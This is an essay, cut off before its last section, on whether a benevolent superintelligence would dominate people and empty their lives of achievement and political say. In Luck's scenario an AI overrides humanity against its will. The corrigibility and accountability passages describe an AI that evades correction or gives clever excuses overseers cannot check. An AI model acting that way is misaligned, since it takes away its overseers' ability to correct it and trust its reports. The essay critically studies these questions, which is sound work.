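A believer could take the third point further than Luck does, by arguing that God is good by nature and so cannot stop being good, while a machine is good only if its engineers succeeded. People would therefore be safer under God than under the machine. This does less to answer the republican objection, because a God who could never do wrong might still overrule people whenever that was best, and they would have no control over that power.

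Luck rejects the claim that we should want to be free, at least without qualification. He imagines two futures in which humanity uses a benevolent superintelligence to develop technologies that make people decadent. To protect their luxury, people decide to attack any alien civilisation that has superintelligence or is close to it. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the AI dominates humanity, but not for humanity's interests at the time.

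Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally" free, or as free as possible while leaving room for a dominator that interferes only when it is right to. Such a dominator would have to count the loss of freedom as a reason not to interfere, so it should let a parent scold a child a little too harshly but stop a parent from burning the child with a cigarette. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because children could not otherwise have adequate care and intimacy. Parents should still raise their children in the least dominating way they can. Luck accepts that adults are not children, and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

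At the end of the paper, Luck concedes that a benevolent superintelligence might be very bad. He claims only that the loss of freedom would not be what made it bad, provided that the right kind of agent caused the loss. He is not particularly confident that an AI would be the right kind.

His two futures show that people should not want unlimited freedom to commit atrocities, but not that the power to prevent atrocities must be unaccountable. An alliance of other states could also stop a war of aggression, and its citizens could afterwards argue about whether it had been right. A parent's power ends when the child grows up, and a court can remove it sooner, but an AI's permanent dominance would have neither limit. The story also depends on the narrator's assurance that the AI acts rightly. The decadent humans in it would see only that a machine had overruled them, as would people under a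 mistaken AI.

### Whether neighbours dominate us too

Luck questions how much freedom is worth, but others doubt that an unexercised power makes anyone unfree. Simpson argues that if it does, everyone is already unfree, since enough people acting together could overpower any of us.

Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. None of them is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two together are. In one version, one master wants to attack and the other two refuse, so the slave is clearly at the mercy of those two. In another version, all three are kind. The only difference is what one master wants, and Pettit holds that a powerful person's wants are no protection. The slave would still be wise to stay on good terms with all three, so Simpson concludes that the slave is still unfree.

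The same reasoning applies to ordinary life. In parts of rural India, villagers have lynched Dalits, members of castes that others called untouchable, for drawing water from a shared well. Suppose everyone in one village now rejects the caste system, and a Dalit draws water there without fear. Only his neighbours' moral convictions protect him, so by Pettit's standard they still dominate him. No institution can prevent this, because other people run every institution.

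Simpson points out that Pettit's theory relies on citizens having power before they organise. In that theory, the state does not dominate citizens because they could resist it together, if necessary by revolution. If Pettit replied that a crowd has no power until it organises, he would have to accept that the state dominates everyone. But if scattered citizens do have that power, they can also use it against any individual. Simpson concludes that people can be free only if other people's inner restraint, which he calls civic virtue, counts as protection.

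Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that people who might combine do not yet have the ability to act together. For example, any two residents could overpower a woman who jogs through a park every evening, and two of them may even want to. But they cannot attack her together unless each knows that the other is willing, each knows that the other knows it, and both can see a way to do it, such as a place to meet. In a decent society, even raising the subject is risky.

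Lovett and Pettit contrast the jogger with a Black customer who enters a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century. Everyone there knows that if one of the white people orders him out, the rest will back the order, so they dominate him even if nobody says a word. Similarly, the citizens of a healthy democracy may be able to resist an abusive government because protesters can expect support, but someone who tried to raise a mob against a random neighbour could expect condemnation.

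This reply works well for the jogger but less well for the slave with three masters, because the masters could easily agree to act together. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave may have reason to fear them, but say that he fears probable future domination and does not yet suffer it, a distinction he might not see. Recruiting accomplices against the jogger is risky because most of her neighbours are decent people, so their virtue still protects her, though less directly.

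The dispute affects the AI case because the republican reply depends on would-be muggers having to find each other, and a superintelligence would need no accomplice. If Lovett and Pettit are right, Sparrow can consistently say that a benevolent AI would dominate people while their neighbours do not. If Simpson is right, goodwill can sometimes protect freedom, and a reliably benevolent AI might leave people free. Simpson mentions Matthew Kramer's example of a gentle giant, which a benevolent superintelligence would make real. The giant could overpower everyone but spends his life foraging and meditating, and Kramer thinks he takes away nobody's freedom.

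Sparrow's argument therefore depends most on the premise that an agent's own restraint never counts as protection. Without it, he can show that the AI would be powerful but not that people would be unfree. The premise looks too strong, since everyone relies on other people's restraint to some extent. He may need only the weaker premise that people become less free as more of their lives depends on a single will that nobody could oppose. If one neighbour turns violent, others may help the victim, but nobody could help if the AI changed its mind. Pettit allows that domination varies in intensity and extent, and an AI that could interfere in any choice of any person would be near the top of both scales.

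Some critics of Pettit, with whom Simpson sympathises, think the real wrong in slavery is inequality of status rather than loss of freedom. On their view, people could reasonably object to being pets even if a perfectly reliable AI left them free.

### From individual to collective freedom

People might enjoy wide personal liberty under an AI and still have no share in governing themselves. Pettit thinks the citizens of a democratic state can control it together, though none controls it alone, if each has equal influence and all are ready to resist. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether such control could survive if the governing body were far more intelligent than the people it governed.

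Rost considers a much milder arrangement than AI dominance, in which a superintelligence holds a limited office under a constitution, for example to check that states keep to a treaty. Human institutions retain every other power, may suspend or dissolve the office, and must periodically renew it. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job. If people could not govern themselves collectively even on these terms, they could hardly do so under an AI with unlimited authority.

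Rost judges the arrangement on six dimensions. An institution has to satisfy all six, although no existing one does so perfectly.

| Dimension | What an institution needs | Result if the AI's abilities far exceed ours |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A justification for its authority that people can accept | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | A duty to explain itself, with penalties for failure | Depends on technical progress |
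| Corrigibility | People who can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People who can effectively contest its decisions | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | A role limited to what lower levels of government cannot handle | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | A wider system that can carry on if it breaks down | Fails, but better institutions might help |

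A central bank illustrates how these checks work when experts know more than their overseers, but not vastly more. Elected politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy even if it causes inflation later, so many democracies leave monetary policy to an independent bank. The bank publishes its minutes, its leaders testify before the legislature, and politicians choose their successors. With the help of staff economists, legislators can tell whether the bank is meeting its inflation target and whether its explanations make sense. Each check can make up for weaknesses in the others. If the minutes are obscure, legislators can question the governor, and if they dislike the answers, they can press for a different governor.

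A superintelligence doing comparable work over a wider field could publish its reasoning and testify, but its overseers might be unable to follow the reasoning and could not tell a good explanation from a clever excuse. It would have no career to lose, and it might find ways around any other penalty. According to Rost, the checks would then fail together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the AI's performance for themselves. This may be too pessimistic about narrow tasks. If the AI's only job were to keep inflation near two per cent, people would not need to understand its methods to see that prices had risen by nine per cent. Rost suggests that any workable proposal would have to confine the AI to areas where people can judge it by its results.

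Corrigibility raises a similar difficulty. In 458 BC the Romans gave Cincinnatus emergency powers, and he resigned within sixteen days, as soon as the crisis was over. But he lived in a society that could have punished him for staying on. A superintelligence might accept correction because it wanted to, but engineers would first need a reliable way to make it want to. They might instead make it unable to evade correction, but nobody has shown how to do this with such a capable system. Rost leaves open whether an AI might choose to accept correction to keep people's trust.

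Better institutions might fix two of the problems with rule by a benevolent AI, both of them familiar. The first is that the AI's role could keep growing, because if it does its first job better than people did, they will have a reason to give it the next one. Independent courts could enforce written limits on that role. The second is that a single AI is a single point of failure, which several AIs that check one another might avoid.

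Domination is harder to remedy. People can reform an office or replace an official who dominates them, but no reform of the office removes power that comes from a difference in ability. Rost adds that Pettit never had to explain what it would mean to contest the decisions of a ruler who greatly outperforms any challenger.

A critic might say that the result was certain from the start, because the six dimensions come largely from theories of human self-government and Rost applies them to an agent whose abilities by definition far exceed ours. Rost replies that the dimensions give varied results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely satisfy accountability, while secret sentencing software partly fails on legitimacy. This shows that the dimensions can be used to distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are the right criteria for a nonhuman ruler. Rost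 accepts that a more permissive theory might be possible, and doubts only whether anyone could build one without giving up commitments central to democracy.

### The best case for AI rule

The failure of legitimacy involves John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that political power is legitimate only if those who hold it can justify its use by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Citizens cannot accept reasons they cannot follow, and Rost distinguishes between reasoning that is opaque and reasoning that is incomprehensible. Reasoning is opaque if people cannot follow it now but disclosure or better tools could make it clear. For example, in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, even though its workings were secret. They were secret only because the company that made it claimed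 a trade secret. Reasoning is incomprehensible if people could not follow it even with full access and the help of any tool.

Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be incomprehensible, because its advantage would come from thinking in ways that people cannot. But a solution can be much harder to find than to check. An AI might draft a peace treaty that no diplomat would have thought of and still explain in ordinary language why each side should sign it. Rost concedes that if the problem turns out to be opacity, engineers might solve it, and the failure of legitimacy would no longer require new theory.

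A defender of AI rule might reply that results matter more than explanations. Robert Dahl objected to rule by the wise partly because no group of people had ever shown the necessary knowledge and virtue, but a benevolent superintelligence might have both. David Estlund's objection would still apply. He calls inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know what her patient should eat, but this does not entitle her to force him to eat it. The Wisconsin court drew a similar line when it let judges use the program to inform a sentence but not to determine it.

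Joseph Raz's service conception of authority offers a way around this objection. On this account, an authority is legitimate if people who follow its directives do better at acting on reasons they already have. A hiker who wants to get down a mountain alive has good reason to obey a guide, even if she cannot see why he avoids an easy-looking slope. The guide's authority comes from the service he does her, not from his knowledge alone. She does not have to understand his reasoning if he has a good record, so the demand for public reason no longer applies. This may be the strongest argument for rule by a benevolent AI. People already want peace, health and a future for their children, and the AI might help them get these more reliably than any government they could elect.

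According to Rost, the case fails because Raz's account applies only where people can judge the authority's record for themselves. The hiker can ask how many of the guide's clients came home. To judge an AI that had reshaped the economy, people would have to estimate how they would have fared without it, which might be impossible after a few decades. The AI could also predict which measures people would use and influence those measures. If it reported that people were happier than ever, they might wonder whether its surveys captured what they cared about, and perhaps only the AI could tell them.

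People who obeyed the AI might do better in every way that matters to them, but they would have to take this on trust. They would have the same evidence if the AI had merely learned what satisfies them.

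## Meaning and achievement when AI does everything better

Suppose people's trust in a benevolent AI is justified, and the AI leaves everyone alone unless asked for help. People might still complain that nothing they do matters, because the AI could do it better. This complaint could refer to three different losses. People might no longer achieve anything, in the sense of doing difficult things that would not have happened without them. Other people might no longer need them. They might also lose their say in humanity's future.

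These losses can occur separately. A newborn baby needs its father, even though changing nappies isn't much of an achievement. A woman who sails alone around the world achieves something, even if nobody needed her to do it. A citizen who votes on whether her country should build nuclear weapons shares in a decision about the future without doing anything difficult. All three losses concern the effect people have, so people could suffer them with their mental abilities intact.

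The definition of achievement may be too strict. Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, so the world would have had the theory without Darwin, yet Darwin clearly achieved something. Perhaps work counts as an achievement if it was hard for everyone who could have done it. By that standard, rival scientists can both achieve something, but it is less clear what a scientist achieves if a machine would have produced her theory in a second for anyone who asked.

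### The Culture and its Minds

*Amputation of Destiny* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that people lose the leading role in their own story when they share a world with vastly superior minds. Its main example is the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels. People in the Culture live in perfect health for about four hundred years and can have almost anything they want, but superintelligences called Minds run the major ships and population centres. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) notes that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman have all named Banks as preferred reading.

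Banks acknowledged in *Consider Phlebas* that the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within was "the urge not to feel useless". It therefore sends people to study less advanced civilisations and sometimes to interfere in their history for their own good. Yudkowsky thinks this cannot give the Culture's people a purpose, since the Minds could do the same work better and faster. *The Culture novels as a dystopia* similarly argues that the Minds could build artificial agents that would outperform the humans who carry out the most delicate missions.

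Yudkowsky finds the same flaw in C. S. Lewis's Narnia. Four children are supposed to be the heroes of *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, but the lion Aslan raises the army and defeats the witch, and he has no obvious need of the children. Yudkowsky then asks readers whether they would still want the Minds if they could have the Culture's health, wealth and freedom without them. He expects many to prefer a world in which humans remain the main characters.

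The philosopher David Chalmers has worried that being inferior to other minds would in itself diminish human lives. Yudkowsky objects only to superior minds "on the same playing field", where they take over tasks and decisions that would otherwise fall to humans. He believes the universe is so large that it already contains minds far greater than his, and those do not trouble him.

He would like people to grow gradually into Minds themselves, rather than stay as they are, and then decide what sort of galaxy to create. In the meantime, he thinks any superintelligence should, if possible, have no conscious experience, so that nobody creates a new kind of person before humanity has decided whether to. This would remove the rival main character, but an unconscious system could still make the final decisions. If people could not overrule it, they would have no more say in their future than the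 Culture's citizens do.

One reader of the essay objected that if people could grow into Minds, someone would do it as fast as possible and then overshadow everyone else. Another thought that humans needed the Minds to protect them from would-be conquerors. The same reader suggested that Minds might always have a use for human work, since a country that is worse at making everything can still sell something to a better one. But a country cannot turn its trading partner into more of itself. If a Mind could make a thousand times as much from the resources that keep one human working, it would do better to use those resources itself. It might still keep the human out of kindness, but not because it needed her.

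### From moral agents to moral patients

In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher describes how people might stop acting even if machines were not hostile. Humans are both moral agents, who can take responsibility for what they do, and moral patients, to whom others have duties and whom others can benefit or harm. Danaher does not think that robots could take away either status, but he compares moral agency to a muscle that weakens without exercise. People who receive every benefit from machines may come to live mostly as patients, like the passengers in the film *WALL-E*, whom robots carry around in motorised chairs.

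People who lose one outlet for their agency can usually find another, so Danaher has to show that automation would affect several at once. He considers three. Without work, people would lose a way to provide for others and develop virtues, even if the state paid them a basic income. In politics and law, an official who cannot understand or question an algorithm's recommendation only rubber-stamps it. In private life, people already let software choose whom they date and manage their exercise.

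Chan (2020), in *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, replies that Danaher needs to support his assumptions that AI will be friendly or neutral rather than destroy humans, and that people will rely on it too much. A benevolent AI satisfies the first assumption by definition. The second is a prediction about behaviour, and the availability of help does not prove it, since someone who owns a car can still walk to work. But even if Danaher is right only about what the machines can do, people who kept working would lose something, because they would know that the result did not depend on them.

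### A life of games

Danaher later came to see withdrawal from useful activity as an opportunity. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) argues that modern employment is bad for most workers and that people should welcome its end. He admits that this creates a paradox. Machines good enough to free everyone from tedious jobs would probably also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, work that many people would like to keep. He had earlier hoped that people could solve this by enhancing themselves and becoming more like machines. He now considers that a gamble, since the technology might come too late or not at all, and success might only draw people back into work.

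Danaher's alternative is a life devoted to games, family and friends. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts rules that make reaching it harder. Danaher adds that a game must be trivial, meaning that winning serves no larger purpose. The skills, friendships and disappointments in it can still be real.

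The main argument for such a life is the satisfaction of craft, which a chess master or furniture maker finds in doing difficult things well. Danaher thinks the need to earn money often spoils this satisfaction. He also draws on Hannah Arendt, who complained that modern life turns every end into a means to something else, and on Brian O'Connor's defence of idleness as freedom from other people's demands.

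Critics may find this life impoverished, since machines would pursue knowledge and relieve suffering while people played. Danaher replies that there are many kinds of good life and no clear ranking among them. He adds that people might even be morally obliged to leave such work to machines. If self-driving cars were safer than human drivers, insisting on driving would wrongly put others at risk, and the same reasoning could apply wherever human effort made things worse.

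Games would preserve achievement in the looser sense of doing something difficult oneself, and would leave people free to look after their friends, but they would not give anyone a share in deciding humanity's future. Danaher suggests that people with more leisure could devote more time to politics, as the leisured classes of Greece and Rome did. Those classes governed, however, and people under AI dominance would not. Political debate might then become a game by his definition, because winning an argument would serve no larger purpose.

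### Which purposes survive in *Deep Utopia*

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning about superintelligence, asks in *Deep Utopia* (2024) what people would live for if everything went well. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs, and people can turn to hobbies, sport, art and conversation. Under deep redundancy, even effort for one's own benefit becomes unnecessary. People would not have to exercise if tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept, or study if an AI could edit knowledge into their brains.

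Which purposes survive depends on how strict a standard someone sets for a purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of the book goes through Bostrom's suggestions from the least demanding standard to the strictest, roughly as follows.

| What someone demands of a purpose | What could still meet the demand |
|---|---|
| It feels good or meaningful | Direct stimulation of the brain |
| It involves enjoying or appreciating something real | Great art, known science, a good cup of tea |
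| It is possible to fail | Games, sports, climbing Everest unaided |
| It makes a difference to somebody | A match that the whole community cares about |
| Nobody created the need just to provide a purpose | Religious ritual, honouring a dead grandmother's wishes |
| It makes a unique difference to many living people | Perhaps nothing |

If a woman wants to make a difference, a friend could pledge to be sad unless she climbs Everest. Her climb would then affect the friend's happiness, but Astral Codex Ten finds this gimmicky. A football team whose town longs for it to win is a more natural example, because the townspeople aren't hoping for a win as a favour to the players.

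Even sports might not survive as a source of achievement. Astral Codex Ten imagines scientists who can calculate from a person's genes and training exactly how much that person will be able to lift next year. A weightlifting contest would then mostly show who had missed a training session. If people could also redesign their bodies, most results would depend on the rules about fair advantage. A society could ban the predictions and the redesign, but it would have to enforce the ban.

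Bostrom's other answer is that a meaningful life may not require achievement. In the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, people live meaningfully partly by producing value in the world. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that life in deep utopia would fail this standard. But people could still love and appreciate what is good, probably better than they can now, and Bostrom asks why that should not be enough. He also thinks intense pleasure and beauty might make up for any lost meaning.

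Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh one kind of value against another, so readers cannot tell whether the pleasures would make up for what is lost. Bostrom does show that, on at least one plausible theory, a life can have meaning without having an effect. People who accept that theory have less reason to fear AI dominance, but anyone who wants to produce value has to look for things that only people can do.

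### Feeling effective and being effective

A benevolent AI could easily make people feel that they mattered. Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), helps explain why this might not satisfy them. This imaginary machine would stimulate your brain so that you would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. Nozick thought people would have reason not to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and not merely have the experience of doing them.

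People may be reluctant to plug into the experience machine partly because they are attached to the lives they already have. Someone who learned that she had been in the machine since birth might refuse to leave it for the same reason. Even so, the example distinguishes feeling that one has achieved something from achieving it, since a person in the machine may feel as proud as a novelist without having written a book.

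The distinction creates a dilemma for an AI that wants to give people important work. Suppose a doctor spends twenty years looking for a cure that the AI already knows. If the AI would have released the cure had she failed, she did not save the patients, however effective she feels. If it would have withheld the cure forever, she did save them, but the AI was willing to let people die to give her something to do. A benevolent AI would hardly choose the second option, so the doctor would not make the difference she hoped to make.

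Games avoid the dilemma because nobody suffers while the players struggle, which may be why Danaher and Bostrom both rely on them so heavily. Bostrom also briefly mentions zones without utopian technology, where a climber who fell into a crevasse could really die, so her skill would affect whether she survived. But if she changed her mind and called for help, someone would have to decide whether to rescue her. Astral Codex Ten suggests that such questions would at least give people something to argue about politically.

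### Chess after the machines won

Chess players have lived with superior machines since IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Jacobs's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules of the game* reports a rating of about 3653 for the chess program Stockfish, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest human player ever. A player rated 800 points lower should expect to score about one point in a hundred games under the standard rating formula. The comparison is rough because programs and people earn their ratings against different opponents.

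Chess players kept their competitions and their audience. Quartz's *Why the chess community actually grew when computers learned to play* describes this growth and suggests that spectators enjoy seeing what people can do within human limits. The New Atlantis points out that while the chess world watched Carlsen defend his title in London in November 2018, much stronger programs were playing one another online.

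People can also learn from superior machines. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that human play in the board game Go became better and more original after AI surpassed the best players. The improvement remained when the researchers excluded every move that matched the AI's choice, so players were probably not just memorising its moves. The study did not establish that the greater novelty caused the improvement. Carlsen seems to welcome what chess players have learned. In an interview reported in 24h's *Carlsen* (2026), he said that people had discovered they were not so good at chess after all, and that AI had made the game more interesting.

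Computers also made chess worse in some ways. Leading players often begin a game with ten to twenty moves memorised from computer analysis. *The Role of AI in Modern Chess* quotes the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik's complaint that "you play your computer's preparation" instead of your own. All twelve slow games of the 2018 title match ended in draws. Experts also lost some of their authority. Prospect's *Escaping checkmate* describes weak players who check their phones and then mock a grandmaster's blunder. Players can no longer adjourn a long game overnight, because a computer would find the best continuation before morning.

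Some players responded by making computer preparation less useful. Carlsen gave up his classical title and promoted freestyle chess, which randomises the starting position. He won its official world championship in 2026, as El Periódico's *Magnus Carlsen reúne tres de las cuatro coronas mundiales de ajedrez* (2026) reported. Others choose slightly inferior moves that their opponents will not have studied. At a major tournament in 2024, the eighteen-year-old Rameshbabu Praggnanandhaa won after playing a move that computers rate as flawed, which forced his opponent to think for himself.

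In *How can humans prosper in the AI era?* (2026), the chess grandmaster Judit Polgar and Ernő Rubik, the inventor of the cube, worry that as AI solves problems faster, people will lose the experience of experimenting, failing and discovering. Chess suggests that people can protect this experience if they want to, but for several reasons the example may not generalise.

Chess is trivial in Danaher's sense. Spectators want to see a human win, and nobody is worse off when the players are weaker than a program. But a patient who needs an operation wants the best surgeon, and if that is a machine, people would die under a rule that reserved surgery for humans.

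Chess players lost their supremacy to computers in one activity, while people went on running everything else. A grandmaster who felt redundant could become a teacher, a scientist or a politician, but he could not do so if machines had overtaken people everywhere at once. Human organisers also ban computers from tournaments and can enforce the ban, whereas under AI dominance, human-only competitions would last only as long as the AI allowed them.

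The experience of chess champions is good evidence that people can enjoy difficult activities in which machines surpass them. It reveals little about losing a share in humanity's decisions, because being a champion never gave anyone authority over anything beyond chess.

### Lives that never shaped history

Most people have never made a scientific discovery or changed the course of a nation, and many of them have lived meaningful lives. Astral Codex Ten argues that most people already fail to meet the strictest demands on a purpose and are "just sort of getting by", which they could also do in utopia. If a medieval farmer did not need to influence the future of civilisation to live a meaningful life, it is hard to see why his descendants would.

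One reply is that the farmer made a difference to the people around him, though no historian recorded it. His children would have gone hungry without his harvest, and his neighbours relied on him when a roof collapsed. A benevolent AI could feed the children and mend the roof, so it might take away even this modest kind of importance.

The problem might extend to family life. In a passage that The Independent quotes, Bostrom writes that at technological maturity parents might be "slightly harming" a child whenever they did some of the parenting themselves. If so, a loving father would have a reason to leave bedtime to a machine. He could insist on doing it himself, but he would then have to see his time with his daughter as partly self-indulgent and slightly harmful to her.

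This assumes that the value of parenting lies in the results and that a machine can produce all of them. Some of what people need from one another depends on who provides it. If a man has hurt his sister, the apology has to come from him, even if an AI could write and deliver a perfect one. A daughter may want her own father at her wedding, even if a machine would be better company. Bostrom allows for this too, with examples such as caring for someone you love or making a gift by hand.

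People would therefore probably still need one another as particular people, even when they no longer needed one another's services. But this need is less secure than the farmer's children's need for food, because the sister needs her brother's apology only as long as she cares whether he apologises. If people came to prefer artificial companions that never hurt them, the need could fade without anyone forcing them apart. A benevolent AI might try to prevent this by being a less attractive companion than it could be, but then even people's importance to one another would depend partly on its restraint.

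The objection from ordinary lives is weakest when applied to humanity's future. The farmer had almost no influence over that future, but other humans did, and his descendants could hope to join them. Many women who could not vote lived rich and useful lives, which shows that exclusion from political power does not make life meaningless. Yet the women who campaigned for the vote were right to think that they lacked something important. People under AI dominance could likewise love their families, excel at their games and still regret that neither they nor their children would ever have a say in what humanity became.

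## How people could lose agency without any AI seizing power

People could gradually hand over their say in the future without any AI setting out to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains what might drive this and why people might be unable to reverse it. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* adds that it could happen even if developers prevented AI systems from seeking power.

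### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without people. A factory owner needs workers healthy enough to turn up, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a film studio needs an audience. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

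Capable AI would weaken people's influence as workers and as customers. If machines do most jobs better and more cheaply, employers have less reason to keep workers content. Workers who lose their wages also have less to spend, so their choices as customers matter less. Some institutions already profit from harming people, as casinos do when they keep gamblers playing. AI systems could pursue such profits more effectively than human employees, who sometimes refuse to take part or tell journalists about the harm.

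Rulers have needed people to enforce their orders as well as to pay for them. In 1917 the tsar lost control of Petrograd when garrison soldiers stopped shooting at the crowds and joined them. An army of obedient machines would not switch sides, so a crowd could not defeat a ruler this way.

Culture also depends on people, because a song or a political creed has so far survived only if people cared enough to repeat it. A creed that destroyed all its followers would have died out with them. Once AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, ideas could spread whether or not they benefit people.

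### A government that no longer needs its workers

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and therefore needs less from its citizens. An invented budget shows how this might work. A government collects 100 units of revenue a year, most of it from taxes on wages. Thirty years later, only a tenth of its revenue comes from wages. The government is considering closing its public clinics, which cost 5 units a year. Without them, illness would reduce wages, and therefore wage-tax revenue, by a tenth.

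| | Now | Thirty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from wages | 70 | 10 |
| Revenue from AI companies | 5 | 75 |
| Revenue from other sources | 25 | 15 |
| Wage revenue lost if the clinics close | 7 | 1 |
| Net effect of closing them on the budget | −2 | +4 |
| Revenue lost in a month-long general strike | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Revenue lost if a fifth of the AI companies leave | 1 | 15 |

At first the clinics bring in more money than they cost, so even a finance minister who cared nothing for the sick would keep them open. Thirty years later, an equally indifferent minister would save money by closing them. That minister could also ignore a general strike, but would have to pay close attention to the AI companies.

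The example considers only money and ignores, for instance, that voters could remove the minister. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and do not serve in armies, yet democratic governments court them because they vote. A defender of the argument might reply that pensioners have always lived among workers who expected to grow old themselves, and that no state has yet had a population in which almost everyone is economically unnecessary.

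Oil states offer mixed evidence on whether governments neglect citizens whose work they do not depend on. Saudi Arabia and Oman have used oil money to pay for public jobs, health care and subsidies, but their citizens have little say in how they are governed. People can therefore be comfortable under such a government and still have little power. *Position* (2026), which argues for a new tax on AI, wrongly lists both countries alongside Venezuela as places where most citizens live in abject poverty, largely because their governments have no incentive to look after them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive oil wealth.

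### How one loss leads to another

People who are weak in one part of society can often get help from another. When British mill owners made young children work twelve hours a day, reformers roused public opinion, and in 1833 Parliament restricted child labour in textile mills. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such protections would weaken together. Companies that earn most of a country's income can use it to influence laws, and the laws can then help them earn more. A government that depends on their taxes has less reason to restrain them. The public might object, but by then the companies' AI systems may be choosing the news and writing much of it.

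*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives culture the leading role in this process because culture shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state. The paper claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the work it cites for this dates from 2014, and Hamilton acknowledges later research that eased some fears about social media.

People might also fail to act in time because nothing dramatic happens. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative account of the years around 2049, describes a scenario in which governments rush to rescue each industry as it visibly collapses, but the slow decline in people's share of the economy never seems urgent enough to deal with.

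*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that these accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI and explain too little about the parts of society they add to the story. The objection seems fair, because the budget example shows why a government might neglect people but not how far wages would have to fall before courts, unions and political parties stopped protecting them.

If the process were completed, AI would be dominant in an unusual way. AI systems would make the decisions that matter, but none of them would have to be a ruler or have any attitude toward people. Pettit's complaint about the kind master might then not apply, but people would also have no master to petition or overthrow.

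### Giving up decisions for convenience

Institutions might stop needing people's decisions, but people might also stop wanting to make them. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that even an AI that acted in humanity's best interests would end human autonomy, because people would find it easier to let the AI decide. The argument makes four assumptions:

1. People have autonomy, and no reward could make up for losing it.
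2. AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until it becomes illogical to make their own and get worse results.
4. Institutions will come to prefer the AI's decisions and resist human ones.

Krook expects people to lose skills as they delegate, which would make them more dependent and give them another reason to delegate. He compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints someone to make another person's decisions. Under one such arrangement, Britney Spears's father controlled the singer's money, work and much of her private life for thirteen years, while she continued to give concerts around the world.

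The first assumption is hard to reconcile with the third. If no reward could make up for losing autonomy, it would be logical to keep making your own decisions, even bad ones. Krook can reply that people are often lazy, tired or overwhelmed, and may give up their autonomy a little at a time. A woman who lets software choose her dinner has not given up her autonomy, and she may never face a single choice that looks like giving it up. But this reply makes the argument depend on how people actually behave, which requires evidence.

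The evidence Krook collects is thin. In a Microsoft survey, 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. This does not show that they had lost any ability, and they may have trusted the AI most with tasks that needed little thought. In another study, 23.1 per cent of students said they used ChatGPT to draft their assignments, which also does not show that they had lost any ability. One of the largest studies he cites used data from over 160 countries to examine the loss of skilled craft jobs in manufacturing. It suggests that people stop acquiring skills when nobody will pay for them, which is different from losing the ability to run their own lives.

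In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) count a lost skill as disempowering only if people needed it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Their example of a loss that isn't disempowering is someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. By this standard, someone who can no longer tell a good argument from a bad one has lost a great deal.

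Spears's case also fits the argument less well than Krook suggests. A court imposed the conservatorship on her; she did not drift into it because it was convenient. She evidently kept the ability to work and to speak for herself, and in 2021 the court ended the arrangement after she told the judge she wanted her life back. An AI that had become indispensable might be harder to dismiss, but that would be because of its power or people's lack of practice, not simply its convenience.

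People who let AI decide for them only because it was convenient would exercise their agency less, but they could start deciding again whenever they liked. They would lose their autonomy only if they lost the ability to decide or somebody took away the option. Driving shows how they might lose the option. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's self-driving taxis had 88 per cent fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than human drivers, according to a study Waymo helped to write. If such results hold up, a government might ban human driving. Krook imagines a car that then refuses to take someone to a friend's birthday party because it is raining. But the ban would be for other people's safety, the reason Danaher gives, rather than for convenience.

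### What happens in conversations with AI

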